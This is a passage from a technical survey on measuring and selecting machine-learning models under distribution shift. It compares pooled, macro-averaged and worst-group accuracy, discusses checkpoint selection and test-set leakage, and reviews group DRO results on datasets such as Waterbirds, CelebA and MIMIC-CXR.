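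Some of this scatter is sampling noise. For each model, Miller and colleagues computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, for the region with the lowest accuracy. They call the method heuristic because it treats that region as if they had chosen it in advance. The bias should be small here because Africa is usually the worst region by a wide margin, but it could matter more for weak models that do about equally badly everywhere.

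With roughly 2,600 African test images, the interval for a model scoring 32% is about ±1.8 points. Comparing two models would require an interval for the difference between their scores.

The linear trend also fails on some datasets. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals range from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals is therefore a poor substitute for a test at the new hospital. The $R^2$ is 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs leaves it at 0.39, so random variation between training runs isn't the main cause. The choice of summary isn't a cause either, because all the test images come from one hospital.

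### When the majority gains and the minority loses

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied data with two subpopulations, a majority that supplies 90% of the training images and a minority that supplies 10%. Their ID test set has the same proportions, while their OOD test set is half and half. If $a_1$ is accuracy on the majority and $a_2$ accuracy on the minority, then

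$$a_{\text{ID}} = 0.9\,a_1 + 0.1\,a_2, \qquad a_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_2 .$$

Here, in-distribution (ID) accuracy is pooled accuracy on the training mix and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the macro average, so the plots of ID against OOD accuracy compare these two summaries directly.

In one study that trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, the points form a curve instead of a line. The curve is most pronounced on the three datasets with a *spurious correlation*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, most cats in one dataset are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The curvature is subtle on the other three datasets, where the minority is merely rare.

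On parts of the curve, models that are better on the majority are consistently worse on the minority. Suppose one model is 2 points better than another on the majority and 10 points worse on the minority. It leads by 0.8 points on pooled accuracy but trails by 4 on the macro average. If it gains $x$ points on the majority and loses $y$ on the minority, the two summaries rank the models differently whenever $y$ is between $x$ and $9x$. The FMoW result therefore may not hold for data with strong spurious correlations.

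### Worst-group accuracy and precision

*Change is Hard* plots worst-group accuracy against other metrics for over 10,000 models, trained with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Adjusted accuracy (the macro average over groups) and balanced accuracy both rise linearly with worst-group accuracy.

This agreement is partly arithmetic, because the macro average includes the worst group's accuracy. With four groups, the worst group has a quarter of the weight. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and the other groups stay the same, the macro average rises by 10 points.

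Worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class, falls as worst-group accuracy rises. The two measures reflect different mistakes. When each group is defined by an attribute and a label, such as ill women, the group's accuracy is the share of ill women whom the model labels as ill. Precision for the class "ill" also depends on the healthy patients, because it falls when the model labels more of them as ill.

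One change can improve the first and damage the second, as an invented example shows. A model gives 10,000 patients a risk score, and a hospital flags everyone above a threshold. The patients are 500 ill women, 500 ill men, 4,500 healthy women and 4,500 healthy men.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ill women | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy on ill men | 50% | 84% |
| Accuracy on healthy women and on healthy men | 98% | 82% |
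| **Worst-group accuracy** | 40% | **80%** |
| **Macro average over groups** | 71.5% | **82.0%** |
| **Pooled accuracy** | **92.7%** | 82.0% |
| **Worst-case precision** | **71%** | 34% |

Lowering the threshold finds 370 more ill patients and causes 1,440 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on the disease and the follow-up test. Worst-group accuracy doubles and worst-case precision halves, although the risk scores stay the same.

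The size of the loss depends on how rare the illness is. If the four groups were equally large, precision would fall only from 96% to 82%. Many of the 20 algorithms give rare classes or groups more weight in training, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. This probably explains part of the negative trend, and the trend might be weaker among models trained without such algorithms.

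*Change is Hard* also lists calibration error among the metrics that trade off against worst-group accuracy, because the two are negatively correlated. Calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. If the plots show the raw error, a negative correlation means that models with better worst-group accuracy also tend to be better calibrated, which is not a trade-off.

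The remaining metrics, which by elimination include pooled accuracy and macro F1, have no consistent relation to worst-group accuracy across datasets. This fits the finding, from the same models, that pooled accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model with high worst-group accuracy.

### Opposite trends inside a single domain

All these studies take the domains or groups as given. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead searched for sets of test images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, the reverse of the usual trend.

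Consider three models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and 100 test photos from a new camera. On the 60 daytime photos, the models score 60%, 75% and 90%. On the 40 night photos, they score 50%, 40% and 30%, because the better models rely more on features visible only in daylight. Over all 100 photos, the scores are 56%, 61% and 66%, so pooled accuracy rises with ID accuracy even though accuracy on the night photos falls.

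Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, looks for such sets without knowing which photos were taken at night. It works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same ID data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out ID data.
2. Test every model on every OOD image, and record the answers in a table of ones (right) and zeros (wrong).
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and give each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
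4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy as low as possible, while keeping the total weight close to $S$.
5. Measure the correlation on the selected images with models that played no part in the search.

The fourth step minimizes

$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\right) + \lambda \left(S - \sum_j s_j\right)^2,$$

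where both accuracies are probit-transformed and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the target size. Weights between 0 and 1 are necessary because there are far too many subsets to try one by one.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public chest X-ray datasets to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. They tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth dataset, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total. For wildlife photos from L46, one camera location in the Terra Incognita dataset, the correlation is 0.89 on all 6,122 photos but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

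For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as a reversal (a correlation of −0.3 or lower). The figures come from their appendix, where the correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46 instead of −0.60. The last column shows the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so limits the influence of extreme ones.

| Test set | Share of examples in subset | Correlation, all images | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
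|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, L46 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their findings hold when they use rank correlations. That is true for most of these test sets, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and one of the two Camelyon17 hospitals. A minority of unusual models probably produces the negative figures for those two. On the 1,000 photos from L46, the rank correlation is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, so the reversal is much less certain than it appears from the figure of −0.77. The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and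 the comments.

The X-ray result shows a limitation of every summary computed from per-domain accuracies. MIMIC-CXR and L46 are each a single domain, so each has only one accuracy to summarize. When better models do worse on some patients within a hospital, the hospital's overall accuracy hides this, and no choice of weights across hospitals can reveal it. Finding it requires labels for the relevant patients or a search over individual images.

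### Whether the search created the result

A search through enough subsets can find one with the desired correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used several controls. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose the settings and the last 20% for the reported correlations. The reversal in the X-rays was weaker but still present when the test models had different architectures from those in the search, so the subset doesn't just reflect the accidental mistakes of one group of models.

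They also compared their subsets with subsets of the same size, drawn either at random or from the images that most models get wrong. Random subsets keep the strong positive correlation, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.89 for 1,000 photos from L46. Small subsets of the hard images usually have correlations near zero, because accuracy hardly varies when nearly every model fails. The correlation for the 1,000 hardest photos from L46 is −0.24. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the reversals.

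These controls hold out models, but they don't hold out images. The correlations come from the same images that the search selected, so they don't show that new X-rays from the same hospital would behave this way. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let $c_j$ be the covariance, across models, between ID accuracy and getting image $j$ right. It is negative if better models tend to get that image wrong. Without the probit transform, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset $T$ is the average

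$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} c_j .$$

If some images have a negative $c_j$, a search can select them and produce a negative trend. The trend will also hold for similar new models, since they tend to misclassify the same images. A small reversed subset is therefore weak evidence of a systematic problem, and the 6% of PACS images may mean little, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge.

A subset with 77% of the images is harder to dismiss. If the average $c_j$ over those 55,000 X-rays is negative, the other 16,433 account for more than the whole upward trend. But a correlation of −0.60 doesn't show how steeply accuracy on the subset falls. The drop from the weakest model to the best could be 20 points or half a point.

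The cause of the reversals is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations, and the X-ray subset differs from the full set in ways that doctors could recognize. For example, 68% of its images have a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall. This modest difference doesn't identify the feature that misleads the models. For other datasets, the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected photos apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

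Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. In a yes-or-no task, a model that reads a mislabeled X-ray correctly is marked wrong, so better models, including held-out ones, would score lower on such images. Comparing the subset with the most-misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because many mislabeled images may count as errors for only some of the models. A panel of radiologists could check by relabeling a sample from the subset.

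In one version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining dissimilar examples. In the conference proceedings, they write that it "can be" one, a wording that fits the evidence better.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that comparisons between even well-defined subgroups can be invalid if patients entered the dataset selectively, unless the researcher makes explicit assumptions about that selection. For example, an X-ray dataset contains only people whom someone decided to X-ray. If doctors X-ray members of one group only when they are very ill, a model may score differently on that group because its cases are easier or harder to read, even if the model treats comparable patients alike.

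## What happens when each summary is used to choose a model

The correlations above describe hundreds of models, but a developer has to choose one, usually the checkpoint or hyperparameter setting with the highest validation score. Researchers can isolate the effect of the summary by changing only how this score is calculated and keeping the same training runs.

### Two checkpoints from the same run

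In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, the researchers trained ERM models on iWildCam and checked them every 1,000 steps on photos from the 32 validation cameras. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and the one with the highest macro F1. The averages over three runs, in percent, are:

| Checkpoint chosen by | Validation accuracy | Validation macro F1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
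| Accuracy | 66.6 | 36.6 | 68.6 |
| Macro F1 | 64.1 | 38.3 | 69.0 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy guarantees that no other checkpoint from the same run scores higher on validation, so test accuracy is the fair comparison. The 2.5-point validation advantage disappears on the test set.

The researchers also found that checking validation accuracy every 1,000 steps, instead of only at the end of each pass through the training data, raised the best score from 64.7% to 66.6%. Some of that increase may be real, but the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, even if the extra checkpoints are no better. The original WILDS baseline had a validation accuracy of 62.7% and a test accuracy of 71.6%, which put it 4 points below the researchers' 66.6% model on validation but 3 points above it on the test.

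Validation and test photos come from different cameras, and half of the cameras in the dataset photographed fewer than five species each. The 32 validation cameras therefore cover a particular mix of animals and backgrounds, and a checkpoint that happens to do well on this mix may not do well on the 48 test cameras.

For FMoW, the researchers compared choosing a model by pooled accuracy with choosing one by worst-region accuracy, using several batch sizes (the number of images per training update) and a higher learning rate (the size of each update). The table shows how many points the model gained or lost when they chose by worst-region accuracy instead.

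| Training setting | Worst region, validation | Worst region, test | Pooled accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 64 | +2.6 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Batch size 32 | +2.9 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Batch size 20 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Batch size 20, higher learning rate | +1.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

Only about a fifth of the validation gain carried over to the test images. All four test gains are positive, but none is convincing alone. At batch size 20, pooled accuracy is 1.3 points lower, a loss of about 6 standard errors, or about 290 more errors on the 22,108 test images. Africa has about 16 fewer errors, if it is the worst region for these models too.

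Luck in the validation images explains part of the shrinkage, and the shift between validation and test explains more. Worst-region accuracy is around 50% on the validation images but only 31% to 35% on the later test images. The worst region can also change. For the original baseline it changed from Europe to Africa, so choosing a model by worst-region accuracy on images from the training period would have meant choosing it for its accuracy in Europe. Worst-region accuracy is especially vulnerable to such changes because it uses the images of only one region.

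The training settings mattered more than the score used to select the model. With models always selected by worst-region accuracy, a smaller batch size and a higher learning rate raised test accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 34.8%. This is about the same as the 34.6% reported for Fish, an algorithm designed for domain shift.

No selection rule that uses only the training domains can always find the best checkpoint. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this by considering two checkpoints that give different answers for some input. An unseen domain could consist entirely of that input, and either answer could be correct. Real shifts are less extreme, but the loss can still be large. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) combined three techniques for handling new domains and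 chose checkpoints by mean accuracy over the training domains. In two types of shift, this captured only about 53% and 26% of the improvement available from choosing the checkpoint with the best test accuracy.

### Selecting for the worst group without group labels

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared specialized training methods with simply balancing the classes or groups. They concluded that group labels matter most for model selection and much less for training. *Change is Hard* credits them with finding that selecting models by average accuracy can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20%.

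That is awkward for developers who have no group labels, so *Change is Hard* evaluates possible substitutes. The researchers recorded many validation scores throughout training and found the checkpoint that each score would have selected. They then compared that checkpoint's worst-group test accuracy with the best value at any checkpoint in the run. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first for the six datasets in the main text and then for all twelve.

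| Validation score | Loss, six datasets | Loss, all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Macro F1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Lowest standard deviation across classes | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Pooled accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy needs only the ordinary class labels, and it was the best of all the scores on 10 of the 12 datasets.

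Worst-class accuracy usually has a smaller advantage than it does on the main-text datasets. On the other six datasets, selecting a model by pooled accuracy loses 5.3 points on average, and selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 2.9. Pooled accuracy loses the most when one class is rare. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, about nine in ten images have the same label, so a model can reach 90% accuracy while getting nearly every image in the rare class wrong. Selecting by pooled accuracy loses 30.9 points there, compared with 0.4 for worst-class accuracy. On ImageNetBG, whose nine classes are equally large, the losses are 0.9 and 0.7.

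These losses overstate the effect of missing group labels. They are measured against the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, partly by luck, and even a developer with group labels in the validation set would often not choose it. When the researchers directly compared selection with and without such labels, worst-group accuracy differed by less than 2 points on average.

An average loss can mislead in the same way as pooled accuracy. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), choosing one training coefficient by average validation loss raised average accuracy by 2.1 points compared with a matched control, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. The 95% interval for the drop is wide, from 3.7 to 21.6 points.

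### When worst-class accuracy misses the worst group

If $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $n_c$ the number in class $c$, the accuracy on that class is

$$A_c = \sum_{g \in c} \frac{n_g}{n_c}\, a_g .$$

Worst-class accuracy pools the groups within each class. It is a good substitute for worst-group accuracy if the groups within a class have similar accuracies, or if the worst group makes up a large part of its class. It should fail if the worst group is a small part of a class on which the model is otherwise accurate, because the other groups keep the class's accuracy high.

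CXRMultisite comes close to this case. It combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. A model can then score well by recognizing the hospital. Suppose a checkpoint detects pneumonia in 80% of patients from the first hospital and 60% from the second, while a later checkpoint detects it in 84% and 30%. Pooled accuracy on pneumonia patients rises from 78% to 78.6%, even though accuracy for those from the second hospital halves.

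On the real data, selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 6.9 points of worst-group accuracy, only slightly better than the 8.2 points lost when selecting by pooled accuracy. Group labels might not help much either. The smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images, so it probably has about 34 in the validation set, too few to measure the group's accuracy to within several points.

CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities, has a similar problem. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in the training set, and worst-class selection loses 5.0 points. On Waterbirds it loses only 0.8 points. Sagawa and colleagues built that validation set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so a failure on one background has a large effect on the accuracy of the class.

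Like macro F1, the substitute pools the images from every site, so it wouldn't help developers find a camera or hospital where a model does badly on all classes alike. But developers usually know which site an image came from, even when they don't know a patient's race or the background of a photo.

The groups can also be inferred. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), the model itself sorts the validation images into groups, and the selection score is the lowest accuracy in any group. Training runs in rounds and stops when the score falls more than 1.96 standard errors below its best value so far, so a small dip, which could easily be noise, doesn't end it. On one dataset the inferred groups were partly wrong and the score ranked checkpoints less reliably, but the selected model still had a true worst-group accuracy of 93.7%.

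### Sixty-four groups and a noisy minimum

With many small groups, selecting by worst-group accuracy can backfire even if every label is correct. Mussard and colleagues tested this on six datasets from Stylized Meta-Album, using the group-balancing method SUBG. They ran automated searches for the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) that gave the best validation score. Separate searches used plain accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the average accuracy of the three worst groups as that score.

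For each dataset, 5 models were trained with the chosen settings on each of 10 random selections of classes and styles. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set, in percent, with standard errors in parentheses. Each individual dataset has 64 groups, and the means are calculated from the datasets' results.

| | Chosen by plain accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
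|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8 (2.1) | 21.5 (1.1) | 22.7 (2.3) |
| Birds | 85.3 (3.4) | 84.2 (3.2) | 94.2 (0.2) |
| Dogs | 31.2 (1.4) | 34.9 (1.5) | 34.3 (1.4) |
| Plants | 64.3 (1.6) | 59.5 (1.0) | 66.9 (1.0) |
| Aerial photos | 56.9 (1.1) | 55.5 (1.6) | 59.1 (1.2) |
| Textures | 5.4 (0.8) | 4.3 (0.9) | 6.6 (1.0) |
| **Mean, 64 groups** | 43.8 | 43.3 | **47.3** |
| **Mean, 16 groups** | 65.9 | 64.6 | **66.4** |
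| **Mean, 4 groups** | 62.3 | 63.9 | **64.1** |

With 64 groups, choosing a model by its accuracy on the three worst groups gives higher worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst group on five of the six datasets. The difference is clear for plants (5 standard errors) and birds (3), and weak for the others. These standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because the five models from each selection of classes and styles share its peculiarities. Choosing by plain accuracy also does slightly better on average than choosing by worst-group accuracy, but the difference of half a point is well within the noise.

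It may seem odd that aiming directly at worst-group accuracy produces less of it. But each candidate's validation score is its true worst-group accuracy plus luck, and the candidate with the highest score is likely to have had a lot of luck. Suppose that the true worst-group accuracies of $m$ candidates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that the selection score has a correlation of $r$ with them. If both are roughly normal, the chosen candidate's true worst-group accuracy exceeds that of an average candidate by an expected

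$$c_m \cdot r \cdot \tau ,$$

where $c_m$ is again the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws, or 2.25 for 50 candidates.

With $\tau$ at 4 points, selecting by a perfect score would yield a candidate 9 points better than average. If luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 6 points to the minimum, $r$ falls to $4/\sqrt{4^2+6^2} = 0.55$, and the expected gain is only 5.0 points. The winner's validation score would be about 16 points above average, but 11 of those points would be luck. A score with almost no noise and a correlation of 0.6 would give a gain of 5.4 points, even though it measures something else. Averaging the three worst groups removes some of the noise and stays close to the target, so its correlation can be higher than either alternative's.

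The downward bias of the minimum wouldn't affect the choice of model if it were equal for all candidates, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. Candidates tested on the same images also share some of the same noise, which cancels in the comparison, but the remaining noise matters more as groups become smaller and more numerous. With only four groups, choosing by worst-group accuracy beat choosing by plain accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

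Mussard and colleagues point to a second problem, which is specific to automated searches. Their search uses the scores of earlier settings to decide which to try next. If the worst group scores zero under most settings, as can happen with the textures, those scores provide almost no information for choosing the next one. The three scores therefore led to different candidates as well as different choices among them, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection as cleanly as the checkpoint comparisons do.

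Plain accuracy does much better here than in *Change is Hard* because Mussard and colleagues balanced the groups in their validation sets. This makes their plain accuracy close to a macro average over groups, whereas selecting by pooled accuracy lost 30.9 points on CheXpert, where one class dominated the validation set. Selecting by an average doesn't necessarily hurt the worst group, but the result depends heavily on the weights.

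Some training algorithms select groups in the same error-prone way, by repeatedly finding the group with the largest shortfall in a fixed sample and correcting the model for it. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) point out in *Shaky Prepend* that this can lead to overfitting, since chance features of the sample influence which group is chosen next. Their algorithm adds random noise to each comparison, which limits the effect of any single example and gives a better theoretical guarantee.

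### Test data that leaks into selection

All of this assumes that researchers don't use the test set to choose a model. *Oracle selection* means choosing the checkpoint or setting with the best test score, which nobody could do for a truly unseen domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much oracle selection inflates results.

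They split the six domains of DomainNet, a set of photos, sketches and other kinds of pictures, into two groups of three, and did the same for NICO++. They trained on one group and tested on the other. For each test domain they recorded how much higher its accuracy was when they chose settings by test accuracy instead of accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Then they required the same settings to serve two or three test domains at once, which produced the following inflation in percentage points:

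| Test domains | Settings chosen for one domain | For two | For three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The inflation can't rise from the first column to the last, because the best accuracy with shared settings is never higher than the average of the best accuracies with separate ones. The size of the drop depends on the data, and here it was 35% to 79%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains. The common practice of holding out one domain at a time corresponds to the first column, where each domain has its own settings.

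An inflation of half a point can change a ranking, because the differences between algorithms are often smaller. In one of Yu and colleagues' new rankings, the algorithms in second to sixth place have average accuracies between 71.8% and 72.0%, so slight use of the test data could put any of the five in second place.

Leakage should be worse for noisier summaries. If ten settings are equally good, the best test score will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors. In the earlier example of 100 equal domains with 50 images each, that excess is 0.9 points for pooled accuracy and 3.7 points for worst-domain accuracy. The worst-domain figure is measured from that summary's expected value, which is already biased.

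Researchers may leak test information without meaning to. Yu and colleagues note that someone can use the test data to narrow the range of settings and then follow an official protocol exactly. They also argue that selecting by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection for any method that claims not to need group labels. By that standard, the fair result for such a method comes from selecting the model by worst-class accuracy or another score that needs no group labels.

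### What each score rewards

Selecting by pooled accuracy favors models that do better on the largest domains and classes, and on CheXpert it led to the choice of a model that almost completely failed on a rare class. Selecting by balanced accuracy, the class-level equivalent of the macro average, lost only a third as much worst-group accuracy as selecting by pooled accuracy over the twelve datasets.

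Choosing the model with the highest worst-domain accuracy favors real improvement where a model is weakest, if the domains are few and large and the same domain is weakest in deployment. Otherwise, the choice reflects luck or strength in a domain that will no longer be the weakest. When there are dozens of domains, averaging accuracy over the worst few is safer. None of these experiments tested tenth-percentile accuracy, which by its formula mainly rewards gains for users whose accuracy is near the tenth percentile.

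Low spread is the most dangerous score to use alone when choosing a model. On NICO++, which has 60 classes, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest standard deviation across classes lowered worst-group accuracy by 29.7 points. A model that gives the same answer for every image is right on one class and wrong on the other 59, so its standard deviation is only 12.8 points. A useful model with class accuracies spread evenly between 50% and 100% has a higher standard deviation, about 14 points. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer has a standard deviation of 50 points, which may be why this score did well on the six main-text datasets, which all have two classes.

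Calibration error has the same flaw, since a model can be well calibrated while being unsure and usually wrong. When Liu and colleagues selected checkpoints by calibration error alone on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, about 95% of runs ended with the checkpoint from before training began. Its accuracy on new domains was around 2%, compared with 61% when they selected by accuracy.

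Liu and colleagues avoided this by selecting in two steps. They kept only the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best macro-averaged validation accuracy, then chose among those by calibration and a related measure of the predicted probabilities. More than one checkpoint qualified in 391 of 540 runs. On the two datasets they hadn't used to develop the rule, the predicted probabilities improved and accuracy on new domains changed by +0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to +0.5. A developer could instead use worst-domain accuracy or the spread across domains in the second step, which would lower macro-averaged validation accuracy by at most half a point, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

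## Training for the worst domain, the tail or low spread

Model selection can only choose among the models that training produced. A developer who wants higher accuracy in the worst domain can instead change the training objective to target it. Comparing the resulting model with an ERM model then shows how much accuracy it loses in the other domains.

At each training step, an algorithm computes a parameter change that would reduce each domain's loss, then applies a weighted sum of these changes. The methods below differ mainly in the weights. Suppose five equally large domains have average losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0. The table shows each domain's weight in the next step, scaled to total 100% before rounding.

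| Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Group DRO, after ten weight updates with step size 0.1 | 9% | 11% | 13% | 16% | 52% |
| q-fair federated learning, $q=1$ | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| 80th percentile of losses, unsmoothed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| V-REx, $\beta=5$ | −4% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 68% |

Training for a percentile can give the worst domain no weight at all. V-REx, which penalizes variance in loss across domains, gives the best domain a negative weight, so the training step pushes that domain's loss up.

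### Group DRO and memorized groups

Group DRO minimizes the highest average training loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat R_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their version keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, equal at the start, and repeats three operations:

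1. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Change the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the step sizes. A group with a persistently high loss gains weight gradually.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on those words. The average accuracies below are for test data with the same mix of groups as the training data.

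| | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
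| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks are all large enough to memorize their training sets, including the 56 photos of waterbirds on land. Once they do, the average training loss and the worst group's training loss are both near zero, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. The failures appear only on test data, because memorizing 56 photos does little to help a network classify new ones.

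*Regularization* keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large parameters or stopped training early. The model then has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective influences which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO.

Even with the penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues accounted for this difference by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 to the loss of the largest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell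 from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler method is to sample every group equally often, which amounts to training for the macro average over groups. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings for each method and obtained these worst-group accuracies, with standard errors in parentheses:

| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
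| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, where group DRO's lead over it was about two standard errors or less. On MultiNLI, only group DRO helped. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's, depending on the dataset. On CelebA the drop was 2 points, or about 400 more errors on the 19,962 test photos, while group DRO labeled roughly 70 more blond men correctly.

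Group DRO doesn't always help this much. Among the WILDS datasets discussed earlier, it clearly beat ERM in the worst group only on CivilComments. The 20 algorithms in *Change is Hard* improved robustness only under certain types of subpopulation shift.

### Group DRO for tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It uses the labeled rows of a new table as context to predict the labels of other rows, without training on that table. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, adapts such models with group DRO. The researchers had no group labels for training, so they clustered the rows within each class and treated the clusters as groups. They trained only 8,320 of TabPFN-3's parameters (0.016%), which help determine how much each context row influences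 a prediction.

Across five benchmarks, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy over groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. LSR, a 2025 method that reweights training rows, reached 51.7% for the worst groups. Training the same 8,320 parameters with ERM gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the objective rather than the extra training.

These figures don't show whether adaptation lowers pooled accuracy, because both measures ignore the groups' sizes. Each attribute's four groups are the combinations of its value and the label, so if a model often misses the rarer label, a group with that label probably has the lowest accuracy for every attribute. Predicting the rare label more often would then raise the lowest accuracy for every attribute, but could lower pooled accuracy, as in the earlier example of a hospital's risk threshold. On a bank marketing dataset, TabPFN's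 mean group accuracy of 73.1% and worst-group accuracy of 43.0% fit this pattern, since a model that scored about 45% on both groups with the rare label and nearly 100% on the other two would have similar figures.

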